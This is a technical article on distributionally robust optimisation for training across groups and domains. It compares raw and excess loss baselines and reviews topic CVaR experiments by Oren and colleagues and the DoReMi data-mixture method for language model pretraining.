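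In the other direction, let $w^*$ be a local minimum of calibrated DRO with finitely many groups and differentiable losses. Then the average loss over some mixture of the groups has zero gradient at $w^*$. Otherwise, a small step from $w^*$ in some direction would reduce every group's loss, and therefore the worst case.

For convex losses, a point with zero gradient is a minimum, so the two problems have the same solutions. Raising the weight of a group is then equivalent to lowering its constant. We can work out the relation for log loss with an unrestricted model and topics that share no sentences. Minimising the largest value of raw loss minus $r_z$ gives topic $z$ the weight

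$$w_z \propto 2^{H_z - r_z}.$$

Adding one bit to a topic's constant halves its weight relative to the other topics. In the example of reviews and news, equal constants give one of the two worst-case solutions found earlier, and constants equal to the entropies give the other. Constants of 4.32 and 2.15, the raw losses after average-loss training, give the reviews a weight of 0.1, which is their share of the corpus.

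The correspondence is weaker for neural networks because their losses are not convex, so a point with zero gradient may be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a single parameter $w$ and two groups, whose losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$ plus a very small multiple of $w^2$. The worst-case solution is $w=0$, where the larger of the two losses is lowest and both are about 0.76. An equal mixture of the groups has zero gradient there, but its average loss is at a local maximum. At $w=2$ the losses are about 0.995 and −0.76, so the average is only 0.12. After any small perturbation, training on the equal mixture would move away from $w=0$, and no other mixture has zero gradient there. An algorithm that adjusts group weights and then descends, as group DRO does, would miss this solution.

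Słowik and Bottou doubt that this situation often arises with large networks, because the loss surface along the training path tends to be almost flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. They consider this likely but don't prove it. If they are right, running a typical DRO algorithm on a large network is much the same as ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture.

Słowik and Bottou illustrate why equal constants can be a bad choice with a data set in which one group's images come from bad cameras. The loss on this group stays higher than on the others however the model is trained. Plain DRO then optimises for that group alone, even if small gains on the bad images make the model much worse on the other groups. In the extreme case, the model becomes as poor on every other group as on the deficient one. If $r_P$ is instead set to the best loss reachable on $P$ alone, training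 favours a single model that does almost as well on each group as a model built for that group. But Słowik and Bottou also say that the better solution is to fix the data collection.

### Absolute or relative performance

Agarwal and Zhang themselves give an example in which raw loss arguably leads to the better decision, whereas the examples of the bad cameras and the coin favor excess loss. The example has three candidate models and two distributions. They write one of the losses as slightly more than 0.5, and the table uses 0.51 for it.

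| Model | Raw loss on $P_1$ / $P_2$ | Largest raw loss | Excess loss on $P_1$ / $P_2$ | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 / 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 / 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 / 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret chooses $f_2$ and DRO chooses $f_3$. Most people would prefer $f_3$, because it is 0.01 worse than $f_2$ on $P_1$ but 0.5 better on $P_2$.

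The model $f_1$ causes this problem, although neither method chooses it. Its loss of zero sets the baseline on $P_1$, so both other models have large excess losses there. If we remove $f_1$, the baseline on $P_1$ rises to 0.5, and the largest excess losses of $f_2$ and $f_3$ become 0.5 and 0.01. Minimax regret then chooses $f_3$ as well. So the choice between two models can depend on a third that nobody would use. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this may happen in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

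Excess loss is also harder to interpret. A raw loss describes the predictions that users receive, whereas an excess loss compares them with the predictions of another model, which users may never see. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how to choose policies from data, acknowledges that regret has no immediate concrete meaning. It suggests reading worst-case regret as the most that a policymaker might have to pay in compensation.

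A more serious objection is that subtracting a high baseline can hide poor service. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 32% of words wrong for speakers with one accent and 8% for speakers with another, while a separate model for each group would get 30% and 5% wrong. The excess errors are 2 and 3 percentage points, so training on excess error concentrates on the second group, even though the recogniser already works fairly well for them. If the first group's baseline is high because the developer collected too few recordings of its speech, subtracting the baseline treats the resulting errors as unavoidable. Słowik and Bottou describe how minority users may then give up on a voice assistant that serves them poorly, leaving the developer with even less data from them.

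They reply that the developer should judge the baselines before using them, by finding the best performance reachable on each group separately and deciding whether those results are acceptable. If they are not, running DRO is pointless, because no choice of constants can make the shared model better on a group than the best model for that group alone. In the speech example, even concentrating entirely on the first accent would only reduce its errors from 32% to 30%. The developer should find out why the separate model does so badly and repair the data or the model. Once the separate results are acceptable, the developer can use calibrated DRO to look for a shared model that comes close to all of them.

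The best loss that a separate model can reach on a small group may be hard to find. Słowik and Bottou recommend adding data from the other groups at a reduced weight, and tuning that weight on held-out data from the small group. If a shared model later does better on that group than the estimated best loss, the estimate was wrong and the developer should replace it.

This answers the objection only if somebody carries out the first step, and subtracting baselines automatically for dozens of groups at a time makes that step easy to skip. The answer also depends on why a group's baseline is high. If news has higher entropy than reviews, readers of news are not getting a worse service, and subtracting the entropy is not unfair to them. But if the loss comes from poor recordings or too little data, the developer can remove it even though the training algorithm cannot. The case for excess loss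 is therefore stronger for text topics than for hospitals or accents. Using the raw loss also involves a judgement, because it amounts to setting all the constants equal.

### Comparisons on regression data

Two recent studies compare raw loss, excess loss and explained variance. Like excess loss, explained variance subtracts a baseline, but its baseline is the loss of a trivial model that always predicts zero (which is the average if the outcomes are centred). This measure has a problem when the inputs are unrelated to the outcome in one group, because any model that uses them does worse on that group than the trivial model. Mo and colleagues show that, in linear regression, maximising the smallest explained variance then returns the trivial model for all the groups.

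They tested the methods on 41,799 kidney transplants at 100 US centres, predicting the time until the transplant failed or the patient died. On the original data, raw-loss DRO, minimax regret, explained variance and ordinary pooled training had similar worst-case excess losses, with pooled training slightly ahead. They then added random noise to the outcomes at the centre with the largest errors, and raw-loss DRO's worst-case excess loss rose much faster than the other methods'. This confirms that noise can mislead raw-loss DRO, but the real centres differed too little in noise for this to matter much on the original data.

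Freni and colleagues trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on house values in the 25 largest counties of California. They divided the counties into five sets of five, trained on four sets and tested on the fifth. The table gives the largest raw squared error among the five test counties, so lower is better.

| Test counties | Ordinary forest | Worst raw loss | Worst excess loss | Worst explained variance |
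|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 | 2.295 |
| Set II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.485 |
| Set III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 | 1.683 |
| Set IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 1.004 |
| Set V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 | 1.063 |

Training on the worst raw loss gave the best result in four of the five sets. Training on the worst excess loss was best only in Set II, and did worse than the ordinary forest in the other four. Set II contains counties that are relatively easy to predict. A few other counties, such as Marin and San Francisco, are hard to predict whichever county the training data come from. If the score is the largest raw error and the hardest counties determine it, concentrating on hard counties is probably sensible.

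The two studies also use different measures. Mo and colleagues measured excess loss, which favours minimax regret, on the kidney data, while Freni and colleagues measured raw error, which favours DRO, on the housing data. The results show how much worse each method does on a measure it does not optimise, but they can't establish which measure a user should care about.

Freni and colleagues also prove a bound on excess loss in environments absent from training. They assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, that the true average outcome in the new environment, as a function of the inputs, is a weighted average of those in the training environments, and that the model family contains all such averages. The excess loss in the new environment is then at most the largest excess loss among the training environments. Explained variance has a similar guarantee. The guarantee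 may fail for raw squared loss when noise levels differ, because the new environment may be noisier than any training environment.

### Limits of the theorems for neural networks

The convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues assumes convex losses, which excludes neural networks. Agarwal and Zhang allow more general models, but their algorithm assumes that one can find the best model for any weighting of the data. The theorems of Słowik and Bottou cover neural networks, but they describe local minima, not the path training takes. Language model training usually stops well before it reaches a minimum. Until then, a topic may have a high excess loss simply because the model learns it slowly, which also affects the group weights.

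The theorems also take the baseline from the same model family, but in practice this baseline is unknown and has to be estimated. For a large network, the lowest training loss on a group may not be a useful estimate. If the network can fit every group almost perfectly, as in the bird experiment, each baseline is close to zero, and subtracting it leaves ordinary group DRO. The estimate then has to come from held-out data. For text, nobody knows how far a separately trained model's loss exceeds the topic's entropy. If this error differs between topics, it shifts the weights.

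## The language-model experiment that removed the baseline

In 2019 Oren and colleagues identified the bias of raw log loss towards high-entropy topics in language modelling, and tested a correction. They estimated the entropy of each topic very crudely, and trained language models with and without the resulting baselines. Their models are small by current standards, and later methods differ in many details.

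They called the complete method topic CVaR. Its adversary chooses among topics by comparing their losses after subtracting a baseline from each. Several later papers use the same name for versions without the baseline.

### How topic CVaR works

Oren and colleagues first sorted the training sentences into topics using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. LDA assigns every word of a sentence to a topic, and the sentence then goes to the topic with the highest total probability. They chose ten topics because this gave stable clusters of sentences with similar meanings. LDA uses only the words, so it needs no corpus labels. However, if a topic contains both reviews and news, the adversary cannot give more weight to one without also giving more to the other.

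Next, each topic gets its own bigram model, which predicts a word from the word before it. The topic's baseline is this model's average log loss on the topic's sentences. Oren and colleagues chose bigram models because these were fast enough for a large corpus and worked well enough in the experiments.

A bigram model ignores most of the context, so its loss is well above the entropy. Using that loss as the baseline does no harm if the excess is the same for every topic. In the earlier example, news has an entropy of 60 bits per sentence and a model loss of 61, and reviews have an entropy of 40 and a loss of 48. If the bigram losses are 75 and 55, both baselines are 15 bits too high. Subtracting them from the model losses gives −14 for news and −7 for reviews, so the adversary still picks reviews by 7 bits. The negative values don't matter, because only the order of the topics and their shares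 affect the weights. If the baseline were 15 bits too high for reviews but only 1 bit too high for news, the differences would be −7 and 0, and the adversary would pick news.

Training then repeats four steps, given here for a single sentence:

1. Draw a sentence $x$ from the training data, note its topic $z$, and compute the model's log loss on it minus the baseline of $z$.
2. Update the running estimate of how common the topic is, $\hat p_{\text{train}}(z)$, and the running average of its baselined loss.
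3. Let the adversary assign new weights $p(z)$ by the rule already described: topics with the highest running averages come first, each up to its cap of $\hat p_{\text{train}}(z)/\alpha$.
4. Update the model by a gradient step, scaled by the topic's new weight relative to its share of the data:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\, \frac{p(z)}{\hat p_{\text{train}}(z)}\, \nabla \ell(x;\theta),$$

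where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate.

The baseline affects only the order of the topics in step 3. The next table adds invented baselines to the three topics from our earlier example of the adversary's choice, again with $\alpha = 0.2$. The last two columns give the factor that scales each update.

| Topic | Average loss | Training share | Baseline | Loss minus baseline | Factor, raw loss | Factor, with baseline |
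|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 35 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0.7 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 1.43 |
| C | 60 | 0.1 | 61 | −1 | 5 | 0 |

Training on the raw loss concentrates on C and ignores B. Subtracting the baseline leaves B with the largest excess loss, and because B's cap is 3.5, it gets all the weight.

Oren and colleagues had to develop this procedure because the usual method, which converts a DRO problem into an equivalent minimisation, would have required the exact average loss on every topic. A language model processes only a small batch of sentences at a time. The adversary's rule loosely follows "Be The Leader", a strategy from online learning that picks whatever would have done best over all the rounds so far. As a result, the weights can jump when two topics change places in the order, whereas group DRO's multiplicative rule moves them gradually.

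Training was unstable at small values of $\alpha$, so the researchers made three changes. They kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or above, so no topic can count more than five times as much as in ordinary training. They set a minimum of 0.1 for the scaling factor, so the zeros in the table become 0.1. They also replaced the plain running average of each topic's loss with an exponential one, which gives recent losses more weight, because a plain average would keep including losses from the start of the run, when the model was barely trained. With these changes, training reliably converged to similar validation losses.

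### Adding news to a fixed set of reviews

The experiment tested whether irrelevant text harms a model. Oren and colleagues built every training corpus from the same 500,000 sentences of Yelp reviews and added different amounts of newswire from the One Billion Word benchmark, a standard collection for language modelling. A mixture with a Yelp share of $s$ has $500{,}000\,(1-s)/s$ news sentences, which is 500,000 at a share of 50% and 4.5 million at 10%. The test set consisted of other Yelp sentences. Since the reviews in the training data stay the same, a model that is robust to added text should do about equally well on the test set whichever mixture it was trained on.

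The researchers removed very short sentences and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with tags for their type. They combined the 10,000 most frequent words of each corpus into one vocabulary, which left out 1–3% of the words in the mixtures. The models were Transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. Average-loss training and topic CVaR used the same architecture, optimiser and settings. The researchers had chosen these settings for average-loss training on Yelp alone, so topic CVaR had no tuning advantage.

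Some of the damage attributed to the news may come from too little training on reviews. A run had 30,000 batches of 500 sentences, or 15 million sentences in all. That makes 30 passes over the Yelp sentences when there is no news (the paper gives 100, which does not match its other figures) but only three passes over the mixture with 10% Yelp. If every mixture had the same number of batches, as the paper implies, average-loss training at 10% Yelp made only a tenth as many updates on reviews as it did without news. Topic CVaR could make up for this by scaling each review update by a factor of up to five.

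With no news in the corpus, the two methods gave the same perplexity, as the theory predicts, because $\alpha$ was then 1 and the adversary had no choice to make. As the Yelp share fell from 100% to 70%, the added news improved predictions on reviews. Below 40%, average-loss training became much worse, and at 10% its perplexity reached 43, compared with 32 when trained on Yelp alone. Stopping training early, at the point with the best perplexity on Yelp validation data, did not help much.

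Topic CVaR with $\alpha$ matched to the Yelp share did almost as well as average-loss training when reviews were common and much better when they were rare. In the mixture with 10% Yelp, Oren and colleagues report that its perplexity was 5.5 points lower than that of average-loss training, at about 37.5. This removed half of the 11-point increase caused by the news data, or about 0.20 of the 0.43 bits per word.

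The researchers also ran an "oracle" version with two topics, Yelp and news, assigned from the true source of each sentence. Topic CVaR performed nearly as well, although its topics were inferred from the words by LDA. Poor topics therefore explain little of the remaining gap between topic CVaR and training on Yelp alone.

The 5.5-point gain is an empirical result that DRO's formal guarantee does not cover. With $\alpha$ at its minimum of 0.2, the adversary can raise the share of reviews at most fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so a test set made up entirely of reviews lies outside the uncertainty set. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 would include it, but Oren and colleagues had ruled out such small values because of unstable gradients.

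In a second test, which went further outside the set, the researchers used TripAdvisor hotel reviews to test the models trained on Yelp and newswire. Both hotel and restaurant reviews cover service, but hotel reviews often mention rooms and location, while restaurant reviews mention food. Average-loss training again got worse quickly as the Yelp share fell from 70% to 10%, and topic CVaR reduced the perplexity by about 4 points. The extra weight on reviews therefore also helped with a kind of review not in the corpus.

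In practice, a developer doesn't know how much the test data will differ from the training data, so they can't match $\alpha$ to the difference. A poor choice of $\alpha$ raised perplexity by 2–3 points, depending on the mixture. Compared with average-loss training, always using 0.2 raised perplexity by 2 points when the corpus was all Yelp, but lowered it when Yelp was rare. This makes 0.2 a reasonable default for someone who expects a large shift, since it can lower perplexity by more than it can raise it.

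Because of the change in weights, topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than average-loss training to typical remarks about food and service in the Yelp test set, such as "it tastes the way food should taste!" Average-loss training did better on Yelp sentences about accidents, addresses and locations, which could also have appeared in the news. It also predicted common news sentences better, but Oren and colleagues don't report perplexity on news, so we can't compare topic CVaR's disadvantage there with its gain on reviews.

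### Removing the topics and removing the baseline

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a method to find out what it contributes. Oren and colleagues ran two.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the topics, so the adversary chose among individual sentences. With $\alpha = 0.2$, perplexity on Yelp exceeded 80 for every mixture, even when the corpus contained only reviews. A perplexity of 80 is 6.3 bits per word, while average-loss training gave 5.4 bits at worst. The researchers attribute the high perplexity to disfluent sentences, so the result confirms on a real corpus the problem that their six-sentence example illustrates.

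The run without topics provides little evidence about the baseline. The method uses one baseline per topic, so without topics it could at most subtract the same number from every sentence's loss, which would not change the adversary's choice.

The other ablation kept the ten topics but removed the baseline, so the adversary compared raw log losses. This directly tests the argument about entropy. Oren and colleagues report that the model was "not completely degenerate" but became less robust than full topic CVaR as the Yelp share fell. They attribute the lower robustness to the higher entropy of the news corpus. They plot the result as a curve without stating its values, so the size of the effect is less certain than the 5.5 points for the full method.

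This sounds milder than their remark, mentioned earlier, about models that concentrate almost entirely on long news stories and other difficult topics. The floor of 0.1 on the scaling factor probably explains part of why a model that focuses almost entirely on news can still be tolerable on reviews. Suppose a corpus is 10% reviews and 90% news, with $\alpha = 0.2$, and that news always has the higher raw loss while reviews always have the higher excess loss.

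| Training | Factor for reviews | Factor for news | Reviews' share of the weighted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Topics, raw loss | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1% |
| Topics, with baseline | 5 | 0.56 | 50% |

The floor gives the reviews 1% of the updates in the second row, where they would otherwise get none. That is a tenth of their share under average-loss training but still a large number of sentences over a long run. With ten topics, the adversary gives five times the weight to the hardest fifth of the corpus, all of it news, and the reviews again get about 1%. A model also learns a good deal about reviews from news, since both are in English. The milder and the stronger remark are therefore compatible. The safeguards that kept topic CVaR stable also limited the harm from removing the baseline, so the ablation may understate the harm raw loss does to a method without them.

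In other respects the design favoured the baseline. The rare text was always the easier text, and the tests were on reviews. Raw loss pushes training towards hard text, so here it was bound to push in the wrong direction. If news had been the rare corpus and the test had been on news, a mixture the researchers did not run, raw loss would have raised the weight of news, and removing the baseline might have done no harm or even helped. The result supports the theory's prediction that raw loss neglects easy topics, but it doesn't establish that a baseline improves worst-case training for every combination of topics.

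Sentence length is another possible explanation, since topic CVaR uses the log loss of whole sentences. The remark about long news stories suggests that length played a part. The bigram baseline corrects for length as well as for unpredictability per word, because its loss grows with every word. The ablation removes both corrections at once. A run with raw loss divided by the number of words would have separated their effects and shown whether this much simpler correction gives most of the baseline's benefit.

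The study also used only bigram baselines. It did not compare them to a stronger model for each topic, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining gap to the Yelp-only model comes from errors in the bigram estimates and how much from the cap on the weights or the limits of a shared model.

The result may also not carry over to current language models. The largest corpus in the main experiment had 5 million sentences, and the researchers did not vary the size of the model. A larger model might learn reviews and news with less conflict between them, which would make the topic weights matter less. The experiment also scored sentences one at a time, so the models had little text from which to recognise a topic. Adding news may therefore have hurt performance on reviews more than it would in a model trained on whole documents.

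### Later versions of topic CVaR

Later researchers have mostly used topic CVaR as a comparison method, and they have tended to omit the baseline. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) proposed an adversary that is itself a language model. Their version of topic CVaR used ten LDA topics and the gradual weight updates of group DRO. Their description includes no baseline, so this version is in effect group DRO on LDA topics with the raw loss.

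The researchers tested topic CVaR on classifiers. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "so" and a comma to the start of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones, which makes a classifier likely to rely on the prefix. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of label and prefix was 2.2% for average-loss training, 5.2% for topic CVaR, and 67.7% for group DRO with the true groups. On two collections of tweets, where the task was to detect toxic language, topic CVaR had lower worst-group accuracy than average-loss training, at 45.3% against 53.2% on one and 16.5% against 19.6% on the other. When the researchers used the true groups in the validation data to select the models, the two methods performed about equally well.

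The missing baseline is probably not the main reason for these results. A reader can usually tell whether a film review is positive, so the labels have little entropy given the text, and the baselines would be low for all topics. The gap between topic CVaR and group DRO with the true groups suggests that the LDA topics did not match the groups on which the classifier failed. LDA can separate Yelp from newswire much more easily than it can separate these groups, because Yelp and newswire differ in vocabulary throughout.

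However, topic CVaR and group DRO can perform poorly even with good groups. In *Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding*, Broscheit, Do and Gaspers (2022) trained models to interpret commands to voice assistants and tested them on sets that contained many unfamiliar phrases or names. They gave both methods the same clusters of commands that they had used to construct the test sets, and both still performed poorly. They suspect overfitting, because some clusters had as few as ten examples, all with similar wording. As they describe it, topic CVaR accumulates each topic's losses and selects the topics where these are highest, again without a baseline.

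In *Robust Debias* (February 2026), Gandhi, Singh and Hegde fine-tuned BERT and three related language models to reduce social stereotypes, and compared their own DRO method with several others. Their formula for topic CVaR uses the raw task loss, without subtracting a baseline. It also lets the adversary choose sentences within each topic, keeping those whose loss is above the topic's cut-off and dropping the rest. All topics therefore stay in training, and the hardest sentences in each get the weight. Oren and colleagues had restricted the adversary to whole topics to prevent it from picking out hard sentences.

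This version had mixed results. When the training data covered gender, race and religion, BERT scored 70.5 with this version, 68.4 with average-loss training and 81.5 with the new method, on a measure that rewards good language modelling and penalises a preference for stereotypes. Gandhi and colleagues blame the weak results on LDA, whose topics had little to do with the social categories of interest. They may be right, but the missing baseline could also have contributed, because the models learned to predict masked words, some of which are much harder to guess from context than others. Since this version differs from the original in both the loss and the choice of sentences, its results are not evidence against topic CVaR as first proposed.

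Later work has kept the baseline under other names. Peroni and colleagues, whose adversary generates synthetic tables, fit several standard predictors to each table, such as random forests and two kinds of boosted decision trees, and use the lowest loss any of them achieves as an estimate of the table's irreducible loss. This is the same idea as the bigram baseline, but a poor fit by one predictor matters less because another may do better. For language models, DoReMi, a method for choosing the mixture of pretraining data, replaced the bigrams with a neural reference model.

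## Evidence from large-scale pretraining

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge corpus drawn from many domains. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text, has 22 domains, including web pages, code, patents and medical papers. Developers have to decide what share of the training data comes from each domain. The Pile's creators set the shares by judgement. GLaM, another dataset, had its shares tuned to the results of later tests, which takes a lot of computation and risks fitting the mixture too closely to those tests.

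*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used worst-case training to choose each domain's share of the training data automatically. It became the best-known application of DRO with difficulty baselines to language models.

### How DoReMi chooses a mixture

DoReMi has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a starting mixture, such as the default shares of the Pile.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains. The baseline for each piece of text is the reference model's loss on it.
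3. Average the domain weights over the whole proxy run, and train a much larger model on data drawn in those proportions.

The proxy's objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \sum_g q_g \big[ L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \big],$$

where $L_g$ is the average log loss per token on domain $g$, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the reference model, and the weights $q_g$ sum to 1. Because the losses are per token, the length of the texts does not matter. The reference model has the same size and architecture as the proxy, which keeps the two losses on a similar scale. The bigram models of Oren and colleagues did not have this advantage.

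At each step, the algorithm draws a batch in which all domains are equally likely and measures the excess loss $\lambda_g$ on each domain. It updates the weights using the group DRO rule with a step size of 1, which multiplies each $q_g$ by $\exp(\lambda_g)$ and rescales. It then mixes in 0.1% of a uniform distribution so that no weight reaches zero. Finally, it updates the proxy with each domain's loss scaled by its new weight.

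Earlier researchers used DRO to obtain a robust model, but in DoReMi, Xie and colleagues discard the proxy model and keep only the domain weights. They train the large model on its average loss, so no worst-case guarantee applies to it. Słowik and Bottou's theorems give some reason to expect this to work, since a DRO solution is usually also a stationary point of average-loss training on some mixture. But their result concerns one model and the weights at its solution, whereas DoReMi averages the weights over a training run and applies them to a model up to 30 times larger.

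### What the reference model measures

The reference loss comes from a shared model trained on the starting mixture, so it does not estimate a domain's entropy or the best loss a separate model could reach on that domain. If the mixture contains very little of a domain, the reference model will do badly there, and DoReMi will treat much of the loss as unavoidable.

DoReMi uses the reference model's own losses as calibration constants. By Słowik and Bottou's result on these constants, a perfectly trained reference model would already solve the proxy model's problem, so DoReMi could return the mixture it started from.

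In practice, DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC, the main web domain of the Pile, from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from ArXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. These changes must come from factors that the ideal case leaves out, such as the order in which a model learns the domains. An untrained model gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities, so its loss is about the same on every domain, and its excess over the finished reference model is largest on the domains that are easiest to predict. Xie and colleagues indeed observed that some domains had very high weights at first and lost them within the first 50,000 of the 200,000 steps. DoReMi averages the weights over the whole run, so a shorter run would give those domains larger shares.

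Xie and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using each round's weights as the starting mixture for the next. On the GLaM data, starting from equal shares, the weights settled after three rounds. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the first round's weights had about the same accuracy as one trained with equal shares. The second round's weights matched the accuracy of the shares that GLaM's developers had tuned on the tests themselves.

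### Clipping the excess loss at zero

The algorithm also departs from the objective by setting each token's excess loss to zero if it is negative, before averaging over the domain. Xie and colleagues say they do this because group DRO needs a non-negative loss.

Suppose the proxy's loss is 1 higher than the reference model's on half the tokens of a domain and 1 lower on the other half. The average excess loss is 0, so the proxy is as good as the reference model on this domain. Clipping the negative differences to 0 raises the average to 0.5. If the proxy's loss on a second domain is 0.3 higher on every token, the average there is 0.3 with or without clipping.

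| Domain | Differences on two tokens | True average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | +1, −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uniformly worse | +0.3, +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The adversary upweights the first domain when it should upweight the second. If the averages stay the same for ten updates, the first domain's weight grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, relative to the second's.

Two models trained on different mixtures will have different losses on individual tokens. If these differences are normally distributed with mean zero on a domain, their average after negative values are clipped to zero is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. A domain can therefore look improvable even when the two models have the same average loss on it. The differences probably vary more in text with many hard-to-predict words. If so, clipping brings back some of the preference for hard text that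 the baseline was meant to remove. None of the studies discussed here measured how much this affected DoReMi's weights.

The exponential rule does not require clipping, because it works with negative numbers and adding a constant to every domain's excess loss leaves the normalised weights unchanged. Clipping each domain's average instead of each token would also avoid the problem in the example, because the first domain would then count as 0.

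### The results reported in 2023

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues used a reference model and a proxy model, each with 280 million parameters, to choose the data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. They compared the large model with another of the same size trained on the Pile's default mixture.

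The worst log-perplexity (average log loss per token) in any domain fell from 1.71 to 1.46. Accuracy on five tasks, mostly answering factual questions, rose from 20.0% to 26.6%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points before rounding. The model matched the default mixture's accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, about 2.6 times faster.

Log-perplexity improved in all 22 domains, even those whose share DoReMi had cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, and that very unpredictable ones also need few because they resemble the uniform guess a model starts with. They illustrate this with three domains over a vocabulary of three tokens. The first domain always produces the same token, the second produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces all three equally often. For each domain, a simple model starts from equal probabilities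 and updates them from the tokens it sees. Their formula for its expected squared error gives the following values for two ways of dividing 30 tokens among the domains.

| Domain | Error with 10 tokens from each | Error with 15, 15 and 0 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same token | 0.0055 | 0.0026 |
| 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0397 | 0.0278 |
| All equally likely | 0.0551 | 0 |

The second division is better for every domain, but the third domain needs no data only because the model's initial guess is exactly right. No domain of the Pile consists of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the example proves that a mixture can help every domain but doesn't explain why the Pile mixture did. What a model learns from varied web text probably also helps it with other domains.

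### Excess loss against its two parts

Xie and colleagues also ran DoReMi with each part of the excess loss on its own. The method favours the domains that are hardest for the proxy when it uses only the proxy's loss, as raw-loss DRO does. It favours the easiest domains when it uses only the negative of the reference loss. All models in this test had 280 million parameters.

| How the mixture was chosen | Worst log-perplexity | Average log-perplexity | Domains improved over default |
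|---|---|---|---|
| Default shares | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| Excess loss | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| Proxy loss alone | 2.66 | 2.62 | 0 of 22 |
| Negative reference loss alone | 4.27 | 4.18 | 0 of 22 |

Without the baseline, the model performed worse on every domain, including its worst one, than it did under the default shares. This is the closest counterpart in pretraining to Oren and colleagues' ablation.

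The version without a baseline tries to minimise the largest raw loss, and an exact solution could not have a higher worst loss than the default mixture. The wrong objective therefore cannot fully explain the worst loss of 2.66. The search for the weights, or their transfer to the final model, must also have failed. The weights probably became extremely uneven. With a step size of 1, a lasting loss gap of only 0.05 between two domains multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 22,000 in 200 updates. The final model may then have trained mostly on one or two hard domains. The ablation is good evidence that this algorithm needs a baseline, but weaker evidence about raw-loss DRO in general.

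It is also unclear how much the domains differed in difficulty. Code and mathematics tend to have a lower irreducible loss than varied web text, as Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adaptive Data Optimization*. But the log-perplexities that Xie and colleagues report for their 8-billion-parameter model on the default mixture are all between 1.58 and 1.71, with 1.65 for code, 1.64 for web pages and 1.63 for mathematics problems. If the raw losses were that close, the baseline had little difference in entropy to correct.

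### Warning signs in the original experiments

The 6.5-point gain is the best of four results. Xie and colleagues repeated the 8-billion-parameter experiment with reference models and proxies of other sizes.

| Size of reference and proxy | Worst log-perplexity at 8 billion | Accuracy at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (default shares) | 1.71 | 20.0% |
| 70 million | 1.63 | 21.1% |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 22.5% |
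| 280 million | 1.46 | 26.6% |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 22.4% |

All four mixtures beat the default, but three gained only 1 to 2.5 points. The largest proxy did not produce the best mixture for an even larger model, although one would expect it to.

Group DRO produced a poor proxy model at 1 billion parameters. The proxy's average log-perplexity was 2.02, compared with 1.87 for a model of the same size trained normally on the default domain shares, and it was worse in every domain. The 280-million-parameter proxy had done better than its counterpart in 19 of 22 domains. The larger proxy's domain weights still helped a little, since a normally trained 1-billion-parameter model that used them reached 1.83.

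The weights also changed with the size of the proxy. The small proxy gave 61% of the weight to Pile-CC and 10% to OpenWebText2, another web collection, while the large one gave them 12% and 33%. Both are web text, so this difference may be harmless, but the share of medical abstracts also rose from 1% to 15%. Xie and colleagues suggest there may be several local minima.

They suspect that the large proxy did badly because it trained differently from the final model. The proxy sees all domains equally often and scales their losses by the domain weights, whereas the final model sees each domain in proportion to its weight. Later work confirms that a weight of 0.6 on a domain's loss need not have the same effect as a share of 0.6 in the data, though results differ on which method is better. For a problem with squared loss and two domains, *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) proves that no mixture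 trained with a shared learning rate can do at least as well as separately tuned learning rates on both domains and better on one. By contrast, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that changing the shares within each batch gave a clearly lower validation loss than scaling the losses.

### Later tests of DoReMi's weights

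Xie and colleagues compared their weights on the Pile only with its default shares. Several later studies added simpler alternatives.

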